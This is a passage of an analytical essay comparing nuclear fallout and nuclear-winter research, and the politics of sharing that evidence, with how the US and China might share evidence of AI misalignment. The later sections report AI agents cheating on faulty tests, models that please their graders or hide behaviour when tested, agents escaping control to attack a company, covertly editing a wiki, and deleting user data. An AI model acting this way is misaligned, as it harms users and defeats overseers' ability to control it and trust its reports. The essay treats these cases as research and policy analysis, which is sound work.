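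Forest fires in western Canada have since confirmed part of this. Their smoke entered the stratosphere in 2017, and satellites tracked it for more than eight months. Yu and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2019 that the smoke rose from 12 to 23 kilometers within two months because its black carbon absorbed sunlight. But it disappeared 40% faster than a standard model predicted, apparently because chemical reactions destroyed the organic part of the smoke. The fires are therefore stronger evidence for the claim that smoke lifts itself than for any particular estimate of how long it stays in the stratosphere.

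### A small war and a large one

Two cases have become standard. In one, India and Pakistan attack each other's cities and the fires put 5 million tons of soot into the upper air. In the other, the United States and Russia use most or all of their arsenals and produce 150 million tons. The temperature and rainfall figures below come from Robock and colleagues' 2007 papers. The other figures come from *Global food insecurity and famine* (Xia and colleagues, *Nature Food*, 2022), which used a newer climate model.

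| | 5 million tons | 150 million tons |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons used | 100 of 15 kilotons | 4,400 of 100 kilotons |
| Total yield | 1.5 megatons | 440 megatons |
| Largest fall in global average temperature | About 1.25 °C | 7 to 8 °C |
| Fall in global rainfall | 9% | 45% |
| Fall in calories from crops | 7% on average over five years | About 90% in the third and fourth years |
| Deaths from the explosions | 27 million | 360 million |
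| Deaths from hunger by the end of the second year | 255 million | 5.3 billion |

A cooling of 7 to 8 °C is larger than the difference between the last ice age and the preindustrial climate. Summer temperatures in that simulation fell by more than 20 °C over much of North America and by more than 30 °C over much of Eurasia. These results are closer to the original nuclear winter estimates than to the milder ones of 1986.

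The TTAPS group's method for calculating optical depth shows why the two cases differ so much. Spread over the whole Earth, 5 million tons of soot is about 0.01 grams per square meter. If each gram blocks as much light as a black screen of 5 square meters, the optical depth is 0.05 and about 95% of a vertical beam gets through. With 150 million tons, the optical depth is 1.5 and only 23% gets through. A 5% loss of sunlight would hardly matter over a few weeks, but over several years it cools the oceans and shortens growing seasons.

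Both cases assume attacks on cities. The small war produces about 3.3 million tons of soot per megaton, ten times as much as the large war and more than 70 times the smoke per megaton in the TTAPS base case. Small bombs set fire to more ground per megaton than large ones, and in this scenario all of them hit densely built areas. If India and Pakistan attacked airfields and missile bases instead, much less would burn.

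The famine estimates require further assumptions. Xia and colleagues fed the climate results into models of crops and fisheries, then calculated how many people each country could keep alive if international trade stopped. Crops fall by only 7% in the calculation, and most of the 255 million deaths occur because countries that depend on imported food no longer get any. The figures are therefore estimates of what would happen if governments hoarded food, which they might well do. In an earlier study of the same small war, published in 2020, Jägermeyr and colleagues used six crop models and estimated losses of 13% for maize and 11% for wheat. They found that trade and reserves could absorb most of the first year's shortage but not several bad years in a row.

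In 2019 Coupe and colleagues ran the 150-million-ton case on a second, more detailed climate model. In this model, the smoke cleared sooner but the Earth cooled even more in the first few years. The two models were built separately, so their agreement is fairly good evidence that this much soot at the assumed height would bring freezing summers. It doesn't confirm the amount or the height, because both runs started with the same soot in the same part of the atmosphere.

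### The dispute with Los Alamos

In 2018 Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, simulated the same war between India and Pakistan. They modeled the fireball of a 15-kiloton bomb and the fire it started, using a suburb of Atlanta as the target, to calculate how high the smoke would rise rather than assume it. They then put the smoke from 100 such fires into a climate model. The fires made about 3.7 million tons of soot, not far below the 5 million that Robock's team had assumed, but nearly all of it stayed below about 12 kilometers, where rain soon removed it. The cooling was small, and none of the simulations produced a nuclear winter.

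The Los Alamos team also ran its climate model with 5 million tons of soot placed at an altitude of 9 to 13 kilometers and got much the same cooling as Robock. The two groups therefore agree on how soot at high altitude affects the climate, but they make different assumptions about how intensely a city burns, which matters because a hotter fire sends its smoke higher.

Robock, Toon and Bardeen answered in 2019 that the suburb contained far too little fuel to represent a crowded South Asian city. They also objected that the simulated wind was strong enough to prevent a firestorm and that the Los Alamos team had followed the fire for only 40 minutes, although mass fires burn for hours. The Los Alamos team responded with further simulations and stood by its conclusion. Wagman and colleagues at Livermore, the other main weapons laboratory, found in 2020 that either side could be right, depending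 on how densely the fuel was packed. Smoke from sparse fuel stayed low and had little effect on the climate, while smoke from dense fuel rose high enough to cool it for several years. Moisture also lifts the smoke, because water vapor releases heat when it condenses in the rising plume.

The historical evidence does not settle the question. American bombers burned 461 square kilometers of 69 Japanese cities between February and August 1945. In a 2018 paper, Robock and Zambri looked for a resulting drop in temperature but could not reliably detect one. They thought the records of smoke, sunlight and temperature were too poor to show whether any cooling had occurred.

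Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, points out that scientists have mostly divided by employer since the 1980s, with those at universities and civilian agencies finding severe cooling and those at the weapons laboratories doubting it. Ross puts more of the blame on the laboratories, which have much larger budgets, do not work with the university scientists and benefit from spending on weapons. These are fair reasons to want others to test the laboratories' models. But Robock has received money from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the dangers of nuclear weapons, so a suspicious reader could make the same complaint about the scientists who find severe cooling. Better measurements of what cities contain and how they burn would do more to resolve the dispute than knowing who paid for the research.

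### What the National Academies concluded in 2025

Congress requested an independent review in a law covering fiscal 2021, and the National Academies published it on June 25, 2025, as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the weapons laboratories, funded the review. The committee that wrote it did no modeling of its own, and fallout was outside its remit. It assessed how well scientists understood each link in the chain from explosions to fires, smoke, climate, crops and finally society.

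It judged that scientists understand the climate fairly well. They know much less about how countries would use their weapons, how cities would burn and how ecosystems and societies would respond. The gaps in the middle of the chain are mostly the ones that divide Robock from Los Alamos:

- Nobody has good maps of how much burnable material modern cities hold, and the city fires of the 1940s may be poor guides because building materials have changed.
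- A blast wave can blow fires out or start new ones, and scientists do not know how well rubble burns.
- Existing fire models often cannot predict how high the smoke from an intense city fire would rise.
- The committee called the removal of smoke by rain "a major unknown".

Each uncertainty adds to the ones before it. The committee concluded that nobody could predict the precise environmental or social outcomes of any particular war, and it did not say which research group was more likely to be right. It recommended that modelers run different models on the same inputs and compare the results, as climate scientists routinely do. Sagan's critics in the CIA had wanted much the same from Soviet and American modelers in 1984.

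The committee also wanted researchers to model more realistic wars and concentrate less on extreme cases, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. Its own largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, which assumes that countries would use about half of their stockpiles. That is less than half the number in the 150-million-ton case. If the warheads were the same size as in that case and hit similar cities, they would produce about 68 million tons of soot. Xia and colleagues estimated that 47 million tons would starve 2.5 billion people, so the smaller war could also starve billions unless most of the targets lie outside cities or the smoke stays low.

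### The United Nations panel

The United Nations had last published a study of the subject in 1988. In the autumn of 2024, Ireland and New Zealand proposed that an independent panel of 21 scientists conduct a new one. The General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved the proposal on November 1 by 144 votes to 3, with 30 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Members Conclude Annual Disarmament Discussion*. The full Assembly approved it on December 24 by 136 votes to 3, with 29 abstentions. The table combines the committee votes from Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* with the final votes from the UN General Assembly's official record, *Nuclear war effects and scientific research* (2024).

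| Nuclear-armed country | First Committee | General Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| China | For | For |
| France, Russia, United Kingdom | Against | Against |
| India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan | Abstained | Abstained |
| United States | Abstained | No vote recorded |

France and the United Kingdom reportedly also tried to get other NATO members to vote against the panel, but they failed. Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Norway voted for it, according to Diaz-Maurin (2024) in *UN to conduct new study of the broad impacts of nuclear war*.

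The British ambassador explained his country's vote in Riley's *The devastating consequences of a nuclear war are already clear*, saying that the world had long known the facts, that the panel could not produce new evidence, and that its aims were vague. Nobody needs a panel to learn that nuclear war would be horrible, but less than eight months later the National Academies found that scientists could not say how far a war would cool the Earth or how many people outside the fighting would go hungry. Those are the main questions for a country such as Brazil or Indonesia. A government that relies on nuclear deterrence may also prefer that nobody publish an official estimate.

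The Secretary-General appointed the members, who serve in a personal capacity, although governments nominated some of them. The panel first met in September 2025 and elected the Mexican physicist Ana María Cetto as its chair. *Briefing by Prof. Ana María Cetto* (2025) describes three working groups, which cover the physical effects, the direct harm to people, farming and ecosystems, and the wider damage to economies and governments. The panel consulted governments and campaigners in New York in April 2026 and planned sessions in Geneva for that September. The General Assembly is to receive the report in 2027, according to *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a page of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs.

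The panel's report will carry less weight as a joint assessment than UNSCEAR's 1958 report, which both superpowers praised. Russia has voted against the new panel twice, and the United States has never voted for it.

### What the nuclear powers did meanwhile

Climate research had its clearest political effect among countries without nuclear weapons. In 2017 a majority of the world's governments adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans having or using the weapons. Ross considers the prospect of severe climate disruption an important reason for the treaty, and the preamble mentions harm to the environment and to food supplies across borders. By November 2026 the treaty had 75 parties and another 26 signatories, according to a UN report reprinted in nuclear-news' *‘Nuclear weapons do not make us safer’* (2026). The parties' first review conference ended on December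 4, 2026 with a declaration against what it called "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence", according to Jiji Press' *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that the conference also agreed on a mechanism to help victims of nuclear weapons but put off creating a fund to pay for it.

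No nuclear-armed country has joined the treaty. The countries that acted on the evidence had no nuclear weapons to give up, so the treaty shows only that the findings can influence governments that have little to lose from restraint.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. Signed in 2010, it allowed each country 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Verification had broken down years earlier. Inspections stopped in 2020 during the pandemic, and in 2023 Russia suspended its participation while promising to keep to the limits. Russia then proposed keeping the limits for another year, but Trump did not take up the offer, according to IENE's *Xi and Putin Signal United Front Against US in Beijing Talks* (2026).

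Two days after New START lapsed, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months. In August the Russian newspaper *Kommersant* reported that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, and that no talks were under way. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

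On November 19, 2026, Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that nuclear war must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, dismissed the line as a repeat of what Reagan and Gorbachev had said in Geneva in 1985. China was not at Geneva, but it had joined the United States, Russia, Britain and France in making the same statement in January 2022. The statement does not commit any country to a particular number of weapons. Earlier in 2026, in a statement about the scientific panel, the UN's disarmament chief had said that governments needed to explain why a nuclear war cannot be won, not just repeat that it cannot.

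The nine nuclear-armed countries also increased spending on their arsenals by 19% in 2025, to a record $119 billion, according to the physicians' group whose appeal appears in nuclear-news' *Over 100 medical journals call for nuclear weapons elimination* (2026).

The United States and Russia also threatened in late 2025 to resume nuclear testing. Trump accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny. The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty of 1996, which would also ban underground tests, still lacks nine of the 44 ratifications it needs, including those of the United States and China. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* reports that there have nevertheless been fewer than a dozen tests in three decades. A new test would almost certainly take place underground, where the 1963 treaty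 allows it, so it would set back arms control without showing that governments had stopped caring about fallout.

### How much this tests the idea

The American stockpile fell after 2006, from about 7,900 warheads to about 3,700 in 2023. Roughly half of that drop came in the year to September 2007, when the United States carried out a decision that President George W. Bush had made in 2004, before the new nuclear winter papers existed. New START followed three years after the papers, but none of its terms came from climate research. It still allowed the United States and Russia to deploy a combined 3,100 long-range warheads, well above the 2,000 at the top of Sagan's range.

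China was the only nuclear power to vote for the panel, but by outside estimates its arsenal also grew faster than any other country's, from roughly 200 warheads in 2006 to about 600 in 2025. It may have supported the study partly because an estimate of the damage would embarrass the United States and Russia, whose arsenals are still several times larger.

Other causes could easily have hidden a modest effect of the research. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States is planning a $175 billion missile defense system that Moscow and Beijing both oppose, and arms control is harder among three powers than between two. New START might have expired in these conditions even if all three presidents had believed every figure in the table above. Robock and colleagues argued in 2023 that fear of the consequences has helped to prevent a nuclear war, and no one can rule this out. But leaders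 have many other reasons not to start one, and no known record shows a recent decision that depended on the effects on climate.

The larger problem is that the United States and Russia never jointly accepted this evidence. US government laboratories dispute the main finding, Russia voted against studying it, and no leader of either country has publicly accepted an estimate of the damage. The years since 2006 can therefore show what happens when independent scientists improve the evidence and governments do not endorse it, but not what these governments would do if they had accepted the finding together.

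The new results may also be harder to act on than the old ones. Sagan offered a threshold that would have left each country several hundred warheads, enough to deter an attack. If 100 small bombs on cities can starve hundreds of millions of people, even the Indian and Pakistani arsenals are too large, and negotiators have no obvious number to aim for. A government that wants to keep its weapons can more easily promise not to attack cities, but, as Sagan noted, nobody can verify such a promise.

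## What the two cases suggest about sharing evidence of AI misalignment

People who write about the AI rivalry between the United States and China often turn to nuclear history. According to the Modern War Institute at West Point, experts and officials regularly compare the first atomic bomb with the possible arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every intellectual field. They use the comparison for different purposes, and the campaign group ControlAI wants a model for international agreements. Its *Cold War to Code War* praises the arms talks that began in 1969 for letting bitter rivals monitor each other with less need for inspectors.

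Thomas Greminger, who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues more modestly in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) that a shared perception of threat may be enough to get rivals to negotiate, as it did over the ozone layer and infectious disease. The fallout case supports this claim, since alarm about fallout helped bring the United States and the Soviet Union into negotiations in 1958. But they took almost five more years to sign a treaty, and in the meantime they carried out the heaviest nuclear testing in history.

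*Today's AI Threat*, an article from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, compares AI directly with nuclear winter. It argues against thinking of AI as a sudden catastrophe like a nuclear attack, because all-or-nothing thinking made the arms race more dangerous. In this view, disinformation and polarization disrupt society through a chain of uncertain effects, as smoke from a nuclear war would. The comparison is between two kinds of harm and leaves open whether rivals would respond to evidence of either.

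Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman come closest to Sagan's argument about a first strike. In "The Manhattan Trap", which the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war* summarizes, they use game theory to argue that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating, partly because the winner might lose control of what it built. If so, winning could ruin a country even if its rival never responded.

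### What a Chinese laboratory could repeat

Some recent evidence of misalignment comes from experiments that almost any AI laboratory could run. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. Honest agents submitted correct code anyway or pointed out the fault. Seven percent of the agents working alone cheated.

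Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16. They could open a file that listed what each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether it had passed. In the first round the file was empty, yet 33% of the agents cheated. Vaid had told only the teams that their code would be accepted if it passed the tests they could see, and traced the increase to that sentence. When Vaid gave the same sentence to single agents, they cheated in 30 of 68 cases. Cheating also spread by example. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

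A Chinese laboratory could repeat this with its own models, but it should write its own instructions. A single sentence raised the rate for agents working alone from 7% to 44%, so a team that copied Vaid's wording might reproduce its effect and mistake that for a general fact about agents. Soviet scientists made a similar mistake when they borrowed American figures and then cited the matching results as confirmation.

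The second example is harder to repeat. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, worked with OpenAI to find out whether training teaches a model to please its grader, the person or program that scores its answers. This is difficult to detect because graders usually reward helpful answers. If researchers convince a model that graders prefer a certain style of code and it starts to write that way, it may be responding to the score, or it may have inferred that users like the style too.

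Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, avoided this problem by further training models on documents written to teach them that the grader would reward one behavior and that users or developers wanted another. They then observed which of the two the models followed. They tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which included no safety training, and found that later versions followed the grader more.

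A Chinese laboratory could copy the method but could not check the result, because it does not have those versions of o3. It could apply the method to successive versions of one of its own models. If the later versions also followed the grader more, that would be better evidence than repeating the test on o3, since the two developers would have used different data and training methods.

OpenAI's published incidents are a third kind of evidence, and nobody can rerun them. By mid-October 2026 the company had disclosed 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In July its agents escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and two outside research firms published technical accounts of the attack in August, but OpenAI left some things out, according to *OpenAI,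 independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

Outsiders can sometimes find traces of such incidents. In September 2026 researchers reported about 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI's agents had been writing there, and the company had not told the public. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how the researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. This is the closest parallel so far between evidence of misalignment and strontium-90 in milk, because the evidence was outside the developer's control and a Chinese researcher could have collected it as easily as an American one.

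Such traces show what the agents did, but rarely why. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), investigators also need activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools the agent used. The developer usually holds all of these. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by METR, which evaluates AI agents, includes 24 incidents from public documents, 21 published by Anthropic and three by OpenAI. Anthropic's large share may mean only that it publishes more. A foreign official could learn something about American systems from this list, but nothing about Chinese ones.

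### Six points of comparison

| Question | Fallout | Nuclear winter | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has anyone observed the harm? | Yes at high doses, no at low ones | No | Minor harm, but no catastrophe |
| Can a rival measure it without trusting the other side? | Yes, in its own rain, milk and bones | It can run its own models, but not observe the effect | Yes in its own systems and open ones, rarely in closed ones |
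| Would the harm fall on the developer's own country? | Yes | Yes, if enough smoke rose high enough | Yes |
| How much advantage does restraint cost? | Little, once both sides could test underground | Most of the arsenal | Little for safety tests, perhaps a great deal for a halt |
| Could a rival check a limit? | Yes, mostly from abroad | Yes for warheads, no for smoke | Perhaps for computing power, hardly for behavior |
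| Does sharing the evidence give away capability? | Yes, because debris reveals bomb design | Only a little | Often, and more so as the evidence gets more detailed |

On the first point, misalignment lies between the two nuclear dangers. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes several developers' reports that the model destroyed their data without permission. That is real damage, but far smaller than the danger that worries people most, that powerful AI systems will do great harm and nobody will be able to stop them. Fallout scientists had a simple rule, the linear no-threshold model, for reasoning from large doses to small ones. Misalignment researchers have to reason from small failures to a possible catastrophe in more capable systems, and they have no agreed rule for doing so.

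People can therefore interpret the same incident differently. The Federation of American Scientists, whose committee reviewed fallout in 1957, describes the main positions on AI in *Converging Risks* (2026). Some people think AI is overhyped, others see it as a "normal technology" that is powerful but manageable, and a third group thinks today's systems may lead to ones that escape human control. A deleted database looks like an ordinary software fault to the second group and an early warning to the third. The Federation warns that waiting for definitive evidence may itself be risky. Governments have the same difficulty. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) lists four dangers on which the major powers are beginning to agree, and describes the unpredictable behavior of autonomous systems as the most debated and the hardest to define.

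Misalignment often harms the developer's own customers first, so companies have a reason to fix many faults without a treaty. That reason is much weaker for faults that customers can't see. For example, a model that has learned to please its grader may do well on every test its developer gives it, and the developer may profit from the model for a long time.

Some forms of restraint require a country to give up more than others. Testing a model before release may delay it by weeks, while halting training could lose the country its lead in AI. In May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called keeping that lead "of utmost importance" (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

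In the earlier example with invented numbers, a country that kept testing gained an advantage worth 3 units. Suppose that racing ahead with AI is worth the same, and that a loss of control would do each country 100 units of harm. A country that thinks its own racing adds 1 percentage point to the chance of such a disaster expects 1 unit of harm, so it races. At 2 points it expects 2 units and still races, although both countries would gain more from a treaty. Evidence would have to convince the country that its racing adds more than 3 points before it would do better by stopping whatever its rival does. Nobody can estimate such a probability to within a few percentage points, so two governments could accept the results of every experiment described above and still disagree about whether to stop.

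Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, sees verification as the first way in which AI differs from nuclear arms. Sullivan (2026) points out in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that missiles and warheads have signatures that a rival can detect and count, while algorithms do not. Computing power is easier to count. According to GCSP, South Korean and Chinese frameworks both single out systems trained with roughly 10²⁶ calculations, and a draft American bill aims for a comparable threshold. If an AI chip manages about 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second in practice,

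10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

A developer with 29,000 such chips would need 100 days. A data center of that size uses as much electricity as a town, so a rival could probably find it. But from outside, the rival could not easily tell whether the chips were training a new model or running an old one for customers. A limit on computing also shares a weakness with Sagan's limit on warheads, because the quantity that can be counted is only loosely related to the danger, and a small model can be much more misaligned than a large one.

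A developer can share a summary of what it found, its method, the logs of what its agents did, or the model itself, and each step gives a rival more to check but also more to copy. Logs of the attack on Hugging Face would help a Chinese investigator understand what went wrong, but they might also show how to break into a company. American specialists faced the same problem in 1954, when they refused to tell Japanese doctors what the ash on the *Lucky Dragon* contained.

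Talks about AI safety can also leak information. Former American officials told the South China Morning Post that such discussions would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Chinese officials can read those comments too, which gives them a reason to disclose less.

### Open-weight models

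Open-weight models avoid part of this dilemma. Their developers publish the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone with enough computers can run it, study its internal workings and train it further. An American team and a Chinese team can test the same model without either revealing a secret. They could repeat Vaid's experiments on it exactly, and they could plant opposing beliefs in it, as Højmark and colleagues did. They could see how its behavior had changed during training only if the developer had also published the earlier versions.

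Two teams that test the same model can confirm a claim about that model. To confirm a claim about AI systems in general, they need to test models that different developers built separately, because otherwise both teams would be observing the same model's quirks.

American researchers can also examine leading Chinese models more closely than Chinese researchers can examine leading American ones, because Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models. The strongest closed models are some months ahead, so evidence from open ones may miss faults that appear only in the most capable systems. The Soviet Union and the United States could respond to evidence about fallout by ending their tests, but a developer cannot recall an open-weight model once other people have copied it. If evidence of misalignment arrives after publication, the developer can do little more than warn the model's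 users.

### American and Chinese scientists and officials

Scientists from the two countries have made more specific joint statements than their governments have. In July 2025, researchers meeting in Shanghai, including Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, signed a statement on keeping advanced AI under human control. Like the scientists at Pugwash, they spoke only for themselves. They warned that some systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their developers' safety measures, and called for limits that governments could verify.

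In April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a discussion on Capitol Hill with two American experts in person and two Chinese experts by video, much as Senators Kennedy and Hatfield had hosted Velikhov in 1983. *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* (Wong, 2026) describes the event and proposes a joint committee to develop tests for dangerous autonomy, power-seeking and hostility to people. The committee would also give scientists a safe way to tell each other about warning signs in closed models.

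Official talks on AI between the United States and China have moved slowly. At the first, in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted an end to export controls, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan recalls that this simple statement took more than a year to negotiate. No further official talks took place until 2026.

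Trump and Xi agreed to restart the AI dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) notes that China announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while the United States at first issued no matching statement. Bessent said the aim was to keep the most powerful models away from dangerous non-state actors. That is easier to discuss than misalignment, because neither government has to admit that its own companies' systems may be faulty.

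The first session took place in September as part of trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments announced another round for November and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Their official texts are nearly identical, except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Neither text defines an incident, and Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear how serious an incident would have to be or what the two sides would tell each other.

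On November 10 Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Both subjects are much closer to misalignment than terrorism is. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, and discussed superintelligence without defining it. Trump warns that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wants the technology to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

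Bessent said in an interview the next day that the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same interview, he called the American lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. The United States had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips three days before the summit. On November 24, Gilad Abiri wrote in the Chinese outlet Caixin that the next round of the dialogue was still due that month. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

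Both governments thus accept in public that AI carries serious risks, and each knows that the other does. But in their announcements they discuss risks and incidents in general, without endorsing any particular finding about misalignment. So far, these announcements are more like the 1985 declaration that nobody can win a nuclear war than like UNSCEAR's 1958 report.

### Lessons for an exchange of evidence

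The nuclear winter case suggests that each country should repeat important results on systems it has built itself. Even then, the results may not be independent, because some developers train their models partly on the output of other companies' models, which may pass on faults. If two laboratories found the same fault, they would have to check whether one model had inherited it from the other. They could reduce this problem by disclosing the sources of their training data. They could also agree beforehand on what counts as cheating by a model, write their own tasks and exchange results on the same day, so that neither could adjust its findings to match the other's.

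Governments should develop ways to check on each other as they gather evidence of danger. UNSCEAR's 1958 report gave them a reason to stop testing but no way to police a ban, and the seismic stations of 1986 were useful partly because scientists set them up before any treaty required them. The new incident channel would let one government warn the other but would not give the other a way to check the warning. Reporting rules would help. California already requires developers to report critical safety incidents, New York sets a deadline of about 72 hours, and Chinese frameworks also call for rapid reports. Yet when OpenAI's agents took over the German wiki, no American law required the company to disclose the incident, according to Fortune. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI but would not say when.

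New data soon undermined the Geneva experts' agreement of 1958. A limit of 10²⁶ calculations for AI training could also become outdated, because better training methods produce more capable models with the same computing power. A treaty that relied on such a limit would need a procedure for changing it.

Rivals may accept a limit that only moves the activity elsewhere, as they did when they took their nuclear tests underground. The equivalent for AI might be a rule that covers only models released to the public, which would let developers keep using their most capable systems internally. Underground testing removed nearly all the fallout, but keeping an AI system inside a company would not remove the danger. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* includes OpenAI's statement, made after the wiki incident, that misalignment shows up during training and evaluation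 as well as in use. A limit on releases could therefore leave part of the risk in place while giving outsiders fewer chances to observe it. The promise to keep humans involved in military decisions is similarly hard to check, because nobody abroad can tell whether an officer weighed a decision or merely approved the machine's proposal.

People will also discount findings that suit the side presenting them. Chinese commentators said Washington wanted AI talks because it feared it was losing the race, according to Asia Times (2026). Bessent said Beijing was interested because the United States was ahead. Each side read the other's concern about safety as weakness. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, reports that Chinese state media accuse the United States of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade, and that past talks turned into airings of grievances. The chip controls make the accusation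 easier to believe, just as the Pentagon's use of nuclear winter to promote missile defense made Soviet officials suspicious.

Evidence is more persuasive when it goes against the interest of the country presenting it. The Soviet experts in Geneva won over suspicious Western delegates by pressing for a more sensitive detection system than a cheat would have wanted. An American report on faults in American models should therefore persuade Beijing more than a report on Chinese ones. It could still arouse suspicion, because a warning about a product also advertises how powerful the product is. An exchange would probably be most credible if laboratories in both countries admitted their own failures. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao 2026), written from Tsinghua University in Beijing, cites the growing number of incidents as a reason for practical cooperation,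 but most of the incidents on public record are American.

### Reasons to doubt the analogy

Governments owned the bombs they tested and could end the tests with an order. In the United States, private companies build AI, and several of them are competing with one another, so Sullivan thinks diplomacy will have to include many more people. A halt to AI development would also deprive businesses, patients and scientists of something they value, whereas nobody outside the weapons programs lost a useful service when atmospheric testing stopped. Sullivan adds that inspectors can distinguish fairly clearly between nuclear power and nuclear weapons, but the same AI model can do medical research and help design a weapon. On the other hand, outsiders can test the AI that companies sell to the public, while weapons laboratories never gave them anything to test.

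Limits on AI are also harder to define. Misalignment comes in degrees and depends on what the developer intended, whereas a nuclear explosion either happens or doesn't. Even in Vaid's simple experiment, a skeptic could reasonably blame the cheating on confusing instructions. The agents were forbidden to cheat, but they were also told that code passing the tests is accepted, and that sentence caused much of the cheating. OpenAI says that neither it nor the wider AI community has a clear standard for reporting misalignment, and negotiators can hardly limit something that developers don't yet know how to report.

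AI changes much faster than nuclear physics did. UNSCEAR took more than two years to write its first report, and the findings were still useful five years later. Højmark and colleagues published their results on OpenAI's o3 more than a year after its release, when newer models had already replaced it. A joint assessment of particular systems would probably be out of date before both governments approved it. Scientists might do better to agree on tests they can repeat on each new model.

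Perhaps the strongest objection is that developers may be able to fix misalignment. Sakharov showed that even a "clean" hydrogen bomb would have produced carbon-14, but no known law of nature requires a capable AI system to be misaligned. If researchers learn why training produces models that please their graders and how to prevent it, both countries could gain more from sharing the fix than from agreeing to stop.

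But the hope of a remedy can also become a reason to carry on, as the promise of a clean bomb did. A remedy might only teach a model to behave well during tests, which would make its developer less likely to notice the danger. Rivals would need a way to detect this before either relied on the other's remedy. Højmark and colleagues suggest that their method could help. It changes what a model believes before a test begins, so researchers can study behavior that the model might otherwise hide when it recognizes the test.
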